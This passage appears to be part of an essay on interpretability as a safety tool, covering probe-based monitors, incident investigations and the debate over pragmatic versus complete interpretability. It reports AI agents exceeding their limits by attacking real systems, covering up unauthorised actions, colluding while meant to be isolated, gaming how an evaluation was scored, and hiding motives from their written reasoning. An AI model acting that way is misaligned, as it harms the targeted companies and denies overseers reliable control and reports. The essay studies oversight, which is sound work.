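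Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. A company could not sensibly block everyone the probe flags, but it could run a slower, more careful check on the flagged conversations, which would be only about 1 per cent of the total.

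A probe can be useful without explaining much. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model that browses live websites. The model had to choose each action from a list of available ones, but about a third of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that didn't exist.

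A probe could predict this before the model had written anything. It ranked an invalid action above a valid one 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invalid actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the number of invalid actions would fall from about 675 to 200. (An action counts as valid if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task.)

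More detailed methods achieved less than the probe. The best intervention on particular attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9 per cent of the invalid actions, and sparse autoencoders found no interpretable features that explained these actions. However, a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect of steering with the probe. The researchers could not have predicted this because they did not know why the method worked.

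### Investigating what went wrong

Investigators have begun to use evidence from inside models to investigate real incidents. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate several incidents involving Claude, including one during cybersecurity testing by AISI. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision.

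If an agent attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of a simulation, clearer information about its surroundings might prevent a repeat. If it knows the company is real, the problem is more serious, and clearer information won't solve it. A record of the agent's actions could look the same in both cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used a different kind of evidence, transcripts, to investigate the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

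Transcripts are good evidence of which agents took part and what they did. They also make it practical to study a large group, while describing the activations of 1,200 agents would take a huge amount of work. Motives are harder to establish, because agents can leave their real motives out of their written reasoning. METR's conclusion about motive is therefore less certain than its count of the agents.

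Internal evidence might have helped with that question, but Anthropic was investigating its own model, partly with tools it had built, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the model. An independent investigator with access to both the transcripts and the activations would avoid both problems, but companies would have to let outsiders study their most valuable models, probably at short notice.

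### Should researchers still try to explain whole models?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an optimistic case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable to deploy it without understanding how it works. His goal was for interpretability to become something like a medical scan by 2027, able to reliably detect most of a model's problems.

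Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the same year that the search for a full mechanistic explanation was misguided. In his view, large models are like other complex systems, which can rarely be explained by a few mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. He preferred to start with a model's overall behaviour and broad patterns in its activations. The direction for being tested, found by simply comparing prompts, is the kind of result one would expect from this approach.

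Nanda came to a similar conclusion after years of working on mechanisms. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, he said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him explaining that models are so complicated and messy that he can't see researchers understanding enough to provide "robust guarantees". Nanda still expects interpretability to be useful alongside other safety methods.

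In December 2025, Nanda's team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which resemble what they eventually want to do. For example, stopping a current model from recognising tests is a proxy for doing the same with future models. The team would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and develop new ones only if those failed. Open-ended exploration would continue, but Nanda suggests checking after about two weeks whether it has produced anything that an objective test can confirm.

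The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for this policy. The team spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful, and learned much more once it tried them on practical tasks. The post doesn't claim that complete explanations are impossible or that everyone should stop looking for them.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this policy makes interpretability compete with methods that don't try to explain anything. Research that improves understanding can lose if its benefits come later, so the field may keep only what scores well on today's tasks. The post also says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation, and the description may be false. The second half of that criticism seems too harsh. The descriptions are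 unreliable, but they led researchers to a real fault in the training data, and a false lead does limited damage when people check it.

Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's post, argued that major scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. The critic said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, and might have achieved less if they had worked only on projects that promised results within ten years. Someone replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements. Both claims can be true, but a researcher who expects dangerous AI within a few years and has time for only one project would choose a different project depending on which claim they acted on.

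Anthropic's interpretability team, which had pursued full explanations for longer than most, described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that over the previous year the team had come to prioritise work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring them, as it already has with OpenAI's Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

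The other reasons are more immediate. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, explain this to the public, and predict how training will affect future models. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. The team still plans to do basic research on how models think and generalise, but a complete explanation is no longer its main goal.

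There is still a case for the full interpretability programme, because only a nearly complete account of a model could show that it has no undetected kinds of deception. A monitor that detects many kinds can't rule out others, and neither can any number of successful audits. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a company that relied on a few successful probes would be taking that risk.

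Cammarata, who thinks individual neurons are readable after all, is more hopeful than Nanda about how much researchers can explain. He points out that AI agents can now run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people never could. If he is right, judgements based on people's slow progress between 2020 and 2025 may be too pessimistic. But agents also speed up the simpler methods, and faster experiments won't help much if the tests of an explanation are weak.

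Practical tools can also depend on research that had no immediate use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the layer for their successful audit because earlier work on circuits had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions showed that the model favoured chocolate but not why.
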